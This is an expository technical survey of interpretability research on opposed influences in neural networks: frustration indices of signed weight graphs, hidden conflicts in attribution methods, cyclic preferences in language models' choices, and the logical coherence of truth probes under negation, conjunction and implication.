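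The frustration score could be tested directly on synthetic tasks with a known omission. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) provides one in which models classify pictures of robots from a list of concepts that omits the shape of their feet. Because the omission is known, researchers can trace each model's failure to a cause. One of the models, a concept embedding model, represents each concept by a vector instead of a single number. It encodes foot shape but makes little use of it. The frustration score would be informative on this task if the direction it singled out corresponded to foot shape, and if the score stayed low once the list was complete.

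## Measuring opposed influences in a network's weights

The frustration score of Parisini and colleagues depends on a list of concepts, a dictionary and a classifier trained for the purpose. A network's weights also have signs, and an analyst can test those signs for conflicts without labelling anything.

### Excitation, inhibition and frustrated cycles

A signed graph of a network represents each unit as a point and each nonzero weight as a link. A positive weight is excitatory, meaning that a rise in the sending unit pushes the receiving unit up, and a negative weight is inhibitory. The graph can omit the biases, which are constants added at each unit, because their effect does not depend on the input.

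The signs are a reliable guide only if each unit's activation function, the rule that turns its summed input into its output, never decreases as that input grows. ReLU meets this condition. It sets negative sums to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so it can block an influence but cannot reverse it.

A cycle in this graph, traced without regard to link direction, is frustrated when the signs of its links multiply to −1. In the simplest case, one unit pushes another up along one path and down along another. A frustrated cycle can also arise between just two layers. Suppose unit A excites both C and D, while unit B excites C and inhibits D. No unit in these two layers receives opposite pushes from the same source, but any later unit that depends on both C and D will receive them from either A or B. If links run only from each layer to the next, the graph has no triangles, so conflicts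 can occur only in cycles of four or more links.

### How much conflict XOR needs

To compute the weighted frustration index, the analyst divides the units into two groups by giving each unit i a label sᵢ of +1 or −1. For a link of weight w between units i and j, the quantity |w| − sᵢwsⱼ is zero if the split satisfies the link and 2|w| if it violates it. The violated share of the total link weight is therefore

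e(s) = Σ(|w| − sᵢwsⱼ) / (2Σ|w|),

and the index is the smallest value of e(s) over all splits.

The function XOR ("exclusive or") gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. A network with two hidden units can compute it:

y = relu(x₁ + x₂) − 2 · relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

The hidden unit h₁ computes the first term and responds when either input is on. h₂ responds only when both are on, and its negative weight then cancels the effect of h₁. Each input therefore raises y through h₁ and lowers it through h₂, which makes a frustrated cycle.

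The four links from the inputs and the link from h₁ to y each have weight 1, and the link from h₂ to y has weight −2, so the absolute weights sum to 7. Putting all units in one group violates only the negative link, which has absolute weight 2. Putting y in its own group violates only the link from h₁ to y, which has weight 1. Every split violates at least one link of a frustrated cycle, and no link has an absolute weight below 1, so the index is 1/7, or about 0.14.

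A network of this kind needs this conflict to compute XOR, because a balanced one cannot. In a balanced network, flipping the sign of every unit in one group makes all links positive. The flip changes a unit's activation function from σ(z) to −σ(−z), which still never decreases. Raising an input then never lowers any unit in later layers, including the output. The original network is therefore monotone up to sign flips, so each input can push the output in only one direction. XOR requires both directions, since x₁ raises the output when x₂ is 0 and lowers it when x₂ is 1. *Why do networks have inhibitory/negative connections?* (2022) proves that networks without negative weights cannot even approximate XOR and so are not universal approximators.

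The converse is false, because a frustrated network can still compute a monotone function. For example, 2 · relu(x) − relu(x) equals relu(x), but a network that computes the difference through two hidden units has an index of 1/5, higher than the XOR network's.

The index also depends on how the weights are scaled. Multiplying the incoming weights and bias of h₂ by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 leaves the XOR network's outputs unchanged. But the total link weight rises to 23.2, the minimum violated weight falls to 0.2, and the index drops below 0.01. Rescaling cannot remove a frustrated cycle, so it never changes whether a network is balanced. It can still change the index, which limits what comparing two networks' indices can show.

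### Searching for the best split

To test for perfect balance, the analyst puts one unit in a group, follows its links to assign the others, and checks whether any unit has to be in both groups. *Learning structural balance of graphs from quantum spectral features* (2026) notes that the test's running time grows only linearly with the size of the graph.

Finding the frustration index is NP-hard, so no known exact method is fast on every large graph. It includes the maximum-cut problem, which is also NP-hard, as a special case. When all links are negative, a split into two groups violates every link inside a group, so the best split is the one with the most link weight between the groups.

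Wendin, Larsson and Altafini (2025) therefore use a greedy method in *Computing frustration and near-monotonicity in deep neural networks*. It starts with a split and computes, for each unit, the weight of its satisfied links minus the weight of its violated ones. As long as any total is negative, the method moves the unit with the most negative total to the other group, which turns that unit's violated links into satisfied ones and vice versa.

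For the XOR network with all units in one group, the totals are 2 for each input, 3 for h₁, 0 for h₂ and −1 for y. Moving y reduces the violated weight from 2 to 1 and leaves no negative totals, so the method finds the best split in one step. In larger networks it can stop at a split that no single move improves but that isn't the best, so its result is an upper bound on the index. The links that remain violated also show where the conflicts are.

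### Seven image classifiers

Wendin and colleagues applied this method to seven networks trained to classify photographs from the ImageNet dataset: ShuffleNet, SqueezeNet, ResNet18, and two versions each of AlexNet and GoogLeNet. These are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter at every position in an image, so a single trained parameter appears in the graph as many links. The graphs have between 0.7 and 4.8 million units and between 0.3 and 2.8 billion links. For each network, they ran the search from 80 starting splits and took the lowest result.

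The trained networks have an index of about 0.4, which is high because the index cannot exceed 0.5. A random split violates half the link weight on average, so the best split violates at most half. Vaccario and colleagues describe a rescaled index, 1 minus twice the original, which is 1 for a balanced network and 0 when the original is 0.5. The trained networks score about 0.2 on that scale.

The index also needs a baseline, since a graph with few cycles has little frustration even if its signs are random. ShuffleNet has 72 links per unit and ResNet18 has 928, so their values could differ by chance alone. Wendin and colleagues compared each network with three null models, generating 80 examples of each.

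| Version of the network | What happens to the weights | Frustration index |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing | About 0.4 |
| Shuffled within layers | Parameters swap places within each layer, and each filter still repeats across the image | Higher than trained |
| Shuffled across layers | Weights swap places throughout the network, and filters no longer repeat | Higher still |
| Reinitialized | Random values replace them, as at the start of training | About 0.5 |

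The trained version had the lowest index for all seven networks. The differences from the shuffled versions were small, but their p-values were below 10⁻⁵⁰. Those p-values overstate the evidence about training in general, because the 80 values for each trained network come from repeated searches of the same weights. The agreement across all seven networks is more informative, though the networks represent only five designs, all for classifying images.

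Shuffling within layers preserves each layer's set of weights, so the trained network's lower index must come from how training arranged them. The cause may be the arrangement of signs, or it may be that training concentrates large weights on a few links, which would make the graph effectively sparser and lower its index even if the signs were random. Shuffling only the signs while keeping the size of each weight in place would separate these explanations, but none of the null models does this.

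For about 500 images, Wendin and colleagues also measured the part of each network that was active, removing the units that ReLU had set to zero and all outputs except the predicted class. The active part's index was nearly always lower than the full network's. They did not compare the active parts with shuffled versions of the same size, so some of this reduction may be due to having fewer cycles.

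They speculate that low frustration could be a form of implicit regularization, meaning a simplicity that training produces without explicit instruction. Testing this would require tracking the index during training and checking whether networks with lower values generalize better.

### Do the outputs move as predicted?

The best split found by the search labels each input value and each output +1 or −1. These labels also predict how the network should respond to changes in its input. If the network were monotone, raising the inputs labelled +1 and lowering those labelled −1 would never lower an output labelled +1 or raise one labelled −1.

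Wendin and colleagues tested this on 1,000 images per network. They changed each image 100 times in the predicted direction, by random amounts, and measured the fraction Ω of the 1,000 outputs that moved as predicted. A frustrated network contains paths of both signs, so they could not know beforehand whether most outputs would move with the prediction or against it. They therefore measured how far Ω was from 0.5 in either direction. They summarized the results with λ, the value for which Ω differs from 0.5 by at least λ in a fraction 2λ of the trials. λ is 0 if the outputs show no tendency in either direction and 0.5 if the network is fully monotone.

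The trained networks had λ between 0.1 and 0.25. A value of 0.2 means that in 40% of trials, either at least 70% or at most 30% of the outputs moved as predicted. With reinitialized weights or random directions, λ almost never exceeded 0.05. For a given image, nearly all changes shifted the majority of outputs the same way, whatever the size of the change. With changes of a fixed, moderate size, the predicted class stayed the same in about 90% of trials.

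These results show that the split identifies a direction to which the networks respond unusually consistently. They are weaker evidence that classification is nearly monotone, because class probabilities depend only on the differences between outputs. If the split puts most outputs in the same group, an image change that raised all the outputs equally would give a high λ without changing the classification. Subtracting the average change from every output before counting would rule this out.

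### Why the theorem does not carry over to transformers

Wendin and colleagues prove that balance guarantees monotone behaviour only for activation functions that never decrease. Many transformers use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that dips slightly below zero for moderately negative sums before returning to zero. This dip is enough to compute something close to XOR with a single hidden unit:

y = −10 · GELU(1.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 3).

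The output is 0.04 when both inputs are 0, 1.00 when exactly one is 1, and 0 when both are 1. The graph has three links and no cycles, so its frustration index is 0, even though the function is far from monotone.

Other parts of a transformer cause the same difficulty. Attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions in a text, divides a fixed total among the positions, so raising one position's score lowers the others' shares. The effect of one position on another therefore depends on the rest of the text and can change sign. Many transformers also normalize each layer's activations by subtracting their average, so raising one value lowers the others.

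A similar problem arises in two of the image networks, the MATLAB versions of AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which reduce each unit's activation when its neighbours are strongly active. Wendin and colleagues calculate that this inhibition is usually negligible at typical activation levels. Ignoring such effects in a transformer would need separate justification. An analyst could instead compute the signs of the influences at a particular input, but the index would then describe the network only near that input.

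### Conflicts on a single input

The weights show which conflicts are possible, but a given input may not trigger them. When only one input of the XOR network is on, h₂ is zero and nothing opposes h₁. When both are on, the contributions of h₁ and h₂ to the output cancel.

Dejl, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability*, define conflict for a given input. Let f be the activation of an output or an internal unit, and let C and C′ be two sets of features. "Removing" a feature means setting it to a neutral reference value, usually zero. C counteracts C′ if

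[f(all) − f(without C)] / [f(without C) − f(without C and C′)] < 0.

The numerator is the effect of adding C when C′ is present, and the denominator is the effect of adding C′ without C. The two sets conflict if either counteracts the other. The size of a counteraction is the smaller of the two effects, ignoring their signs.

For example, they describe a unit that estimates the risk of a heart attack as relu(0.9x₁ − x₂), where x₁ is chest pain and x₂ is pain that worsens with breathing. When both symptoms are present, the estimate is 0. Without x₂, it would be 0.9, so x₂ counteracts x₁ by 0.9. The unit's graph has no cycles, and its function is monotone up to sign flips. A conflict in this sense therefore requires only evidence on both sides, not a contradiction among the weights.

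Attribution methods, which score how much each input contributed to an output, can miss this kind of conflict. A common approach multiplies each input by the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with that input. The unit's summed input is −0.1, where ReLU is flat, so the gradient is zero and both symptoms get a score of zero. Dejl and colleagues call a conflict hidden if the method gives the counteracted features a total score of zero, or if it does not give the two sides scores of opposite sign. They call it underreported if the score is smaller than the conflict.

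In the XOR network, the gradient method can make conflicting inputs appear to agree. Setting x₁ to 1 alone raises the output from 0 to 1, and then setting x₂ to 1 lowers it back to 0, so the two inputs conflict. But when both inputs are 1, the gradient method gives each a score of −1, which suggests that they push the output in the same direction.

Dejl and colleagues' method, CAFE, keeps separate positive and negative scores for each feature as it moves through the network. For the XOR network, it would give each input a positive score of 1 and a negative score of 2. A setting between 0 and 1 determines how much weight CAFE gives to effects that other features cancelled. They prove that when this setting is 1 and the reference value is zero, CAFE neither hides nor underreports the smallest conflicts at individual ReLU units. The guarantee does not extend to the whole network. For example,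 relu(−relu(1 − x)) is always zero, but at x = 1 CAFE gives x a score of +1 and the bias −1.

In their first case study, they trained networks on seven tabular datasets and tested how well each method's scores predicted the effect of changing the inputs. At the middle setting, CAFE matched or outperformed every method of similar speed on ordinary networks, and did so on five of the seven datasets for transformers designed for tables. On one set of credit data, its error for large changes was 30.2, compared with 36.3 for the best of those methods, but on census data the errors were 51.84 and 51.85.

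Dejl and colleagues' second study, which they describe as exploratory, used conflict to diagnose unfamiliar inputs. They trained a network on pairs of handwritten digits, one above the other, each of which indicated the correct label, then replaced the lower digit with either a random digit or a picture of clothing. Both changes reduced the network's largest output by similar amounts, but only the random digit tended to increase the conflict score. A measure of conflict might therefore distinguish contradictory evidence from missing evidence when confidence alone does not.

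They also estimate that 49% of units in the ordinary networks and 30% in the transformers are involved in conflicts that gradient methods miss. They got these figures by counting inactive units with nonzero inputs. The true shares could be lower, because this count includes units whose inputs all push them down and so don't conflict.

### Images that excite and inhibit a feature at once

*Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* (Hamblin, Saha et al., 2024) examines how a vision network keeps a feature from responding to the wrong images. A "banana" feature, for example, should not respond to a duck's bill. Analysts had usually looked for the images that activate a feature most, and sometimes for those that suppress it most. But ReLU sets negative values to zero, so a strongly suppressed feature has the same output as one that is merely inactive. Hamblin and colleagues also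 found that people shown the images that most excite a feature could pick out those that most inhibit it in the first layer, but not in later layers.

They looked instead for images that both strongly excited and strongly inhibited a feature. They multiplied the activation of each unit in an earlier layer by the feature's gradient, then added up the positive and negative results separately. An image is "maximally tense" if both sums are large. For a unit that detects curves, some of these images had a curve in the preferred orientation in one place and an opposing curve elsewhere. In others, the excitation and inhibition came from the same spot, which made the images harder to interpret.

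Small networks trained on XOR showed the same pattern when both inputs were on. An "or" unit excited the output while an "and" unit inhibited it. This is the circuit with index 1/7, and the opposition between the two units is part of how the network computes XOR.

Superposition can create tension that has no such function. Hamblin and colleagues trained networks to compute the absolute values of six numbers, which takes 12 hidden units if each number has its own pair. With 12 units, each number affected only its own output, but with 10, 8 or 6, a number also excited and inhibited the outputs for other numbers, and these effects mostly cancelled. A large image network showed signs of the same problem. For 20 random units in a layer, the images that most excited each unit were nearly all different, but in deeper layers the images with the strongest combined influences were often the same for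 many units.

An analyst who finds opposed influences in a large network therefore can't assume that the features are related. Hamblin and colleagues concluded that a clear account of inhibition in deep layers would require methods for separating superposed features, such as those then being developed for language models.

### How superposition leads training into conflict

Preliminary work from January 2026, available only as an informal write-up, suggests that superposition also creates conflicts among the signs chosen during training. The researchers trained a network to remove noise from lists of 3,072 numbers, in which two or three entries were 1 and the rest were 0. The network had only 1,024 hidden units, so it had to store three times as many features as it had dimensions. Training data was effectively unlimited, so a small sample can't explain any irregularity in the weights.

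When the researchers gave a network more hidden units than features, it reached a regular solution in which each hidden unit handled at most one feature and the weights took only five distinct values. With superposition, the magnitudes of the weights into the hidden layer clustered near zero or 1.5, with irregular scatter within each cluster. The arrangement of zero, positive and negative weights looked random.

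Their explanation is that the training error is lowest when the feature directions are all at right angles, which is impossible for 3,072 directions in 1,024 dimensions. Changing a sign to reduce the overlap between two features changes their overlaps with others, so no set of signs minimizes the overlap for every pair, as with the triangle of magnetic spins. Many arrangements give about equally low error, and training settles into one of them. Some pairs of features overlap more than others in this random arrangement, which produces the small irregularities in the weights.

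The frustration here is in the training objective, which doesn't imply that the finished network has a high frustration index. In the researchers' more exact description, all the nonzero weights into a given hidden unit have the same sign. Reversing the hidden units whose incoming weights are negative makes all these weights positive, so the links into the hidden layer contain no frustrated cycle, and any such cycle would have to include links to the outputs.

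The researchers chose an unusual activation function, the cube of the hyperbolic tangent, and a modified error measure because these made the theory easier to derive. A version with GELU and a more common error measure also produced irregular clusters, although its weights were no longer independent of one another. Their theory also predicts Gaussian scatter within each cluster, but the scatter in the outer clusters was not Gaussian. They suspect that the network was too small for the theory to apply fully and that the weights have further structure not described by the theory.

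## Testing rankings, negation and implication

If A opposes B, then B opposes A equally, but rankings and implications have a direction and can be inconsistent in other ways. A ranking is inconsistent if it places A above B, B above C, and C above A. Truth judgements are inconsistent if a statement and its negation are both judged true. Researchers look for these failures in a model's answers and in the scores that probes read from its activations. A failure in the answers does not establish a failure in the probe scores, or vice versa.

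### When comparisons can run in a circle

If a probe gives each item one score and the higher score wins, the comparisons cannot form a circle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, because A's score would have to exceed itself. Turning the scores into probabilities does not change this. In the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, item i beats item j with probability σ(sᵢ − sⱼ), where sᵢ and sⱼ are their scores and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). That probability exceeds one half exactly when sᵢ is larger than sⱼ.

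A readout that takes both items' vectors at once can produce a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The quarter-turn comparison of three arrows at 120 degrees does this because it amounts to taking the sine of the angle between two arrows. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026), a paper on modelling preferences for training language models, uses the same construction for n items spaced evenly around a circle. Item i beats item j by sin(2π(j − i)/n), so with five items, each one beats the next two and loses to the other two.

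The paper also draws on a general theorem about tables in which i beats j by exactly as much as j loses to i. Any such table is a sum of comparisons made in separate planes. Each plane gives item i two coordinates, bᵢ and cᵢ, and contributes

bᵢcⱼ − cᵢbⱼ.

A ranking is the special case where every item has c = 1, which leaves bᵢ − bⱼ. If all the arrows in a plane lie on one side of a line through the origin, sorting them by angle gives a consistent order, so the comparisons can form a circle only if the arrows surround the origin.

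An ordinary linear probe for rank therefore cannot reveal a cycle, even if the network computes one. To find the cycle, an analyst has to fit a readout of both vectors or test the items pair by pair.

### Splitting comparisons into scores and cycles

Measured comparisons usually mix a ranking with some circularity. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, separate the two with a method from Hodge theory, the branch of mathematics that splits flows into independent components. Let Yᵢⱼ be the margin by which i beats j, so that Yⱼᵢ = −Yᵢⱼ. The method chooses the scores that minimize the sum of

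(Yᵢⱼ − (sᵢ − sⱼ))²

over all compared pairs. The margins that the scores cannot explain form the cyclic part.

Suppose A beats B by 3, B beats C by 2, and A beats C by 2. When the data cover every pair equally, the best score for an item is the sum of its margins divided by the number of items. This gives scores of 5/3 for A, −1/3 for B and −4/3 for C.

| Comparison | Measured margin | Difference in scores | Cyclic part |
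|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B over C | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| A over C | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Sum of squares | 17 | 14 | 3 |

A margin of −1 for A over C is the same as a margin of 1 for C over A, so in the cyclic part A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by 1. The cyclic part accounts for 3/17 of the sum of squared margins, or about 18%.

This example contains no cycle, since A beats B and C, and B beats C. A cyclic part shows only that no set of scores reproduces the sizes of the margins. An analyst should therefore report the number of triples that form real cycles as well as the cyclic share.

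The result also depends on the scale on which the margins are measured. Under the Bradley–Terry model with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the log-odds that the higher-scored item wins are 1, 1 and 2, and the first two add up to the third, so there is no cyclic part. The corresponding win rates exceed one half by 0.23, 0.23 and 0.38, which leaves a cyclic part of 0.03 on each link. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) avoids this by splitting the margins before converting them into probabilities. An analyst with only win rates must choose a conversion, and a bad choice could create a small cyclic part.

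Chance produces a large cyclic share when there are many items. Scores for n items can account for n − 1 independent differences, but there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Random margins of equal variance therefore have an expected cyclic share of 1 − 2/n, which is about 33% for three items and 96% for fifty. A share of 18% is unremarkable for three items, but for fifty it would indicate a strong ranking.

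When some pairs are missing, Jiang and colleagues split the cyclic part into a "curl", which is circularity within triangles, and a "harmonic" part, which runs around longer loops that no triangles fill. If four items are compared only in a ring and each beats the next by 1, the whole pattern is harmonic, and a search for inconsistent triples would find nothing. When the conflict is mostly local, the broad ranking is still usable. In one of their examples, gourmets may disagree about hamburgers and hot dogs, and about caviar and truffles, but nearly all prefer caviar and truffles to hamburgers and hot dogs.

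Unlike the frustration index, the Hodge split is easy to compute exactly, because it needs only a least-squares fit. Jiang and colleagues caution that cycles are not necessarily errors. A person who judges by several criteria can produce them, and so can a group whose members are each consistent.

### Cycles in language models' answers

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a kayak or seeing global poverty fall by 10%. They presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers into a probability for each choice. They sampled triples of outcomes at random and checked for cycles, in which a model chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. The cycle rate fell as models became more capable, and it was below 1% in the largest ones. Random choices would give a rate of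 25%, because two of the eight possible sets of answers to three comparisons form a cycle.

This is strong evidence of consistency in the models' average preferences. It is weaker evidence of consistency in single answers, because combining the two orders can hide a contradiction. A model that always picked the first option would get a probability of 50% for every pair, which looks like indifference.

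Mazeika and colleagues summarize each model's choices with a Thurstonian model, in which every outcome has a utility with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The fit improved with capability, and they conclude that large models have coherent value systems.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, dispute the idea that a model's choices reflect a single ordering plus noise. They gave seven open-weight models every pair from a set of 50 items in each of four tasks. The models had to pick the funnier joke, the person to sacrifice to a runaway car, the larger city or the isotope with the longer half-life.

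They tested for strong stochastic transitivity. Under this condition, if A beats B and B beats C, each at least half the time, A must beat C at least as often as the higher of those two rates. They measured the average shortfall from this condition and compared it with simulations of a single noisy ordering. For nearly all combinations of model and task, the shortfall was larger than expected from the simulations. When they held the wording and order of the prompt fixed, the result was significant in every combination (p < 0.01).

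This test does not by itself refute the Thurstonian model, because Chawla and colleagues simulate every item with the same amount of noise, whereas Mazeika and colleagues let the noise vary between items. Suppose A, B and C have mean utilities of 2, 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 3, 0.5 and 0.5. B then beats C 92% of the time, but A beats C only 74% of the time. This breaks strong stochastic transitivity even though the items' mean utilities have a clear order.

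An actual cycle of preferences would refute both models, because in each of them the item with the higher average score wins more than half the time. Chawla and colleagues report one in GPT-OSS 20B, which chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, and the executive over an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman over the athlete. The low cycle rate in *Utility Engineering* does not rule out such cases, particularly since its lowest rates come from the largest models, while Chawla and colleagues tested models with 7 to 35 billion parameters.

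Chawla and colleagues propose that a model draws on several orderings, each consistent in itself. Suppose it uses the orders ABC, BCA and CAB equally often. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two thirds of the time, so the majority answers form a cycle.

Mixtures of up to five orderings predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single ordering in most cases. Some mixtures reveal items that a model ranks inconsistently. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver, the 19th largest US city, third in two of its orderings and 41st in its main one. Of the triples that included Denver, 13.8% broke strong stochastic transitivity, compared with an average of 5.7% for the task.

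The mixture cannot explain all of the intransitivity. In 8 of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fit put practically all the weight on a single ordering, yet the fixed-prompt test still found significant intransitivity. Chawla and colleagues also acknowledge that noise shared between comparisons could look like several orderings. They suggest examining activations to check whether the inferred orderings exist inside the model.

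### Probes that read a utility

In *Utility Engineering*, researchers passed each outcome through a model by itself and trained a linear probe to predict the outcome's mean utility and variance from the activations. In larger models, the probe predicted choices almost as well as utilities fitted directly to the model's answers, so the activations contain much of the information needed to rank the outcomes. This doesn't show that the network's own comparisons are transitive. Because the probe scores each outcome separately, its predictions would be transitive even if the network used the same activations to make circular comparisons.

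In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that a network uses such a score. They had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose which of two tasks to carry out, fitted a utility to each task, and trained probes to predict it. On new tasks, the correlation between predicted and fitted utilities was 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen.

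They then added the probe's direction to Gemma's activations on the words of one task and subtracted it from those on the words of the other. Across the range of strengths tested, the chance that Gemma chose the task with the added direction rose from about 1% to about 99%. A random direction of the same size had no effect. A score-like quantity can therefore control Gemma's choices, although a smaller cyclic influence could also affect them.

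The score also depends on the role the model is playing. When Gemma played its usual assistant role, the probe scored harmful tasks 4.52 points lower than benign ones on the same topics. When Gemma was instructed to play an evil character, the probe scored the harmful tasks 1.15 points higher. A probe trained on a separate text-encoding model did not show this reversal, so the wording of the conversation alone probably doesn't explain it.

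Scores read under one persona always give a consistent ranking, but comparisons pooled across personas can form a cycle because each persona may rank the items differently. This fits the explanation by Chawla and colleagues but does not confirm it, because Gilg and colleagues changed the persona deliberately, whereas the cycles appeared under fixed prompts. A more direct test would be to fit two readouts to the same activations, one that subtracts scores and one that can also represent cycles, and compare how well they predict held-out pairs. If the second did better even with the prompt and persona fixed, the cycles would more likely come from how the network compares items.

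### What truth scores must satisfy

Logical relations between statements limit the scores a truth probe can coherently give those statements. Let p(A) be the probability that a probe assigns to statement A, based on the activation A produces.

| Relation | Condition on the scores | Scores that break it |
|---|---|---|
| A and its negation | They sum to 1 | 0.9 for "Paris is in France", 0.8 for "Paris is not in France" |
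| A, B and "A and B" | The conjunction scores no higher than either part, and no lower than p(A) + p(B) − 1 | 0.6 for A, 0.7 for B, 0.8 for "A and B" |
| A implies B | B scores at least as high as A | 0.9 for "Paris is in France", 0.7 for "Paris is in Europe" |
| A and B mean the same | They have equal scores | 0.9 for "the cup is to the right of the dog", 0.6 for "the dog is to the left of the cup" |

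These conditions follow from the same arithmetic as the limits on how often features can be active together. Frequencies counted on one set of inputs meet those limits automatically. Truth scores can violate the conditions because the probe computes each score from a different sentence, so their coherence has to be tested empirically.

The conditions apply only if the scores are probabilities. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that most truth probes measure an activation's distance from a boundary between true and false examples. Rescaling that distance to between 0 and 1 does not make it a calibrated probability, meaning one that matches how often such statements are true. A model may also treat both a statement about an invented city and the statement's negation as neither true nor false, which a probe with only two categories cannot represent.

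### How early truth probes failed under negation

Researchers once hoped to find a model's beliefs by looking for coherence itself. In 2022, Burns and colleagues introduced contrast-consistent search, which trains a probe without telling it which statements are true. It takes pairs consisting of a statement and its negation and minimizes the average of

(p(A) + p(not A) − 1)² + min(p(A), p(not A))².

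The left-hand term is zero when the two probabilities sum to 1. A probe could achieve this by always outputting 0.5, so the other term rewards it for pushing one probability towards zero.

Truth satisfies this objective, but so does any other property that holds for exactly one statement in each pair. A probe that gave 1 to every sentence without "not" and 0 to every sentence with it would have zero error. Burns and colleagues tried to prevent probes from using negation this way by subtracting the average activation of the affirmative and negated forms separately before training. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, list other properties that this step doesn't remove, such as whether most Westerners believe a statement or whether it is both true and easy to verify. In earlier experiments, they found that probes trained with this method became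 unreliable when sentences were rephrased with negations.

Probes trained on labelled statements had the same weakness. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell reported high accuracy with data that contained sentences such as "Penguins can fly" but no negated ones. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negations to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when the probes had some training on other negated sentences.

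### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Part of the trouble with negation comes from the layer at which the analyst reads the activations. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a separate probe at every layer of four Llama and Gemma models on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France", then tested the probes on sentences such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia".

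In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, the probes were nearly perfect on new affirmative sentences from layer 4 onwards. On negated sentences, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, meaning that they almost always scored false sentences higher than true ones. Guessing would give 0.5. A probe that detected only whether the city and country match would behave this way, because the two match in true affirmative sentences and in false negated ones.

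The same probes worked on negated sentences in the middle layers. Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variation lay along a direction that reverses under negation and along one that does not. The shares were about 0.38 and 0.1 at layer 7, and both were about 0.33 by layer 12. In later layers, the direction unaffected by negation dominated. At layer 7 the network had not yet combined "not" with the rest of the sentence, so an analyst who read only that layer might wrongly conclude that the model contradicts itself about Paris.

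Conjunctions have caused less difficulty. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes trained on simple facts also classified sentences joined by "and" or "or" in Llama-3.1-8B, with better results for "and" on several topics. But a probe can classify well and still be incoherent. If it scores two true statements at 0.7 and their conjunction at 0.8, it classifies all three correctly but breaks the rule that a conjunction can't be more probable than either of its parts.

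Implication is harder to test, because the analyst has to see how one statement changes the score of another. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, placed supporting, contradicting and negated sentences before a statement and measured how the truth score from a probe changed. The scores generally changed with relevant context, but they often changed with sentences that should have made no difference too. Moving a premise's representation along the probe's direction also changed the score of the conclusion. The direction therefore seems to play some part in how the model draws inferences, even though the scores are not fully coherent.

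In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) measured coherence numerically in 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The test statements concern city locations, medicine uses and word meanings, and some refer to invented things. For each statement P, one probe gives the probabilities that it is true, false or neither. Another does the same for conditional sentences of the form "Given x, P".

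In the logic they use, "Given x, P" has the same value as P unless x is false, in which case it is neither true nor false. The scores for x, P and the conditional are coherent only if

- true(P given x) ≤ true(P)
- false(P given x) ≤ false(P)
- false(x) ≤ neither(P given x) ≤ neither(P) + false(x).

No more than 0.21% of the pairs met all these conditions in any combination of model and topic. This is weaker evidence of inconsistency than it seems, because the conditions leave almost no room for measurement error. If false(x) is zero, none of the conditional's three probabilities can exceed the corresponding probability for P, and since both sets sum to 1, they must be identical. Dies and colleagues used only statements x that the probe did not classify as false, so false(x) would often be small, and two separately trained probes will rarely agree exactly.

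The distance to the nearest coherent set of scores is more informative. Its median was 0.015 for cities, 0.052 for medicines and 0.062 for words. A distance of 0.05 means that each probability would typically have to change by 5 percentage points. Dies and colleagues describe the scores as approximately coherent. However, a small distance is easy to get, because a probe that ignored x and repeated its scores for P would also nearly meet the conditions.

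Their probes still responded somewhat to x. The researchers define the stability of a belief as the share of other non-rejected statements that leave its score above a threshold. Average stability was typically 0.88 for cities and 0.71 for medicines, so about 29% of the conditions pushed a typical medical belief below the threshold. Most statements about different medicines have little bearing on one another, so these drops resemble the effect of irrelevant context that Schouten and colleagues found. They may indicate more incoherence than the small distances suggest.

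Dies and colleagues also tested whether stability predicts how a model answers. They paired beliefs with similar truth scores and challenged the model's answer about each one three times. The model's confidence changed more, on average, for the less stable belief in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and topic, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference was entirely above zero in only 11. Scores read from activations are thus modestly related to the model's answers and cannot be used in place of them.

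Answers can also look coherent when the beliefs behind them are not, because different beliefs can lead to the same choice. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) therefore uses linear probes to decode the beliefs of models fine-tuned for a task in which they update those beliefs over five rounds. The probes recovered the prior, likelihood and posterior of an ideal Bayesian assistant. The decoded beliefs did not depend on the order of the evidence, and they responded appropriately to noise. The result is favourable but the setting is narrow, and some of the coherence may come from the probes, which were trained to reproduce the beliefs of an assistant that is itself coherent.

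### Coherence as a condition on belief

Herrmann and Levinstein argue that coherence helps determine whether a representation counts as a belief. They propose that a belief-like representation should meet four requirements: it should be accurate on questions the model should be able to answer, coherent across logically related statements, uniform across subjects, and used by the model to produce its output. Each requirement can be met to varying degrees, as it is in people, whose beliefs aren't perfectly coherent either.

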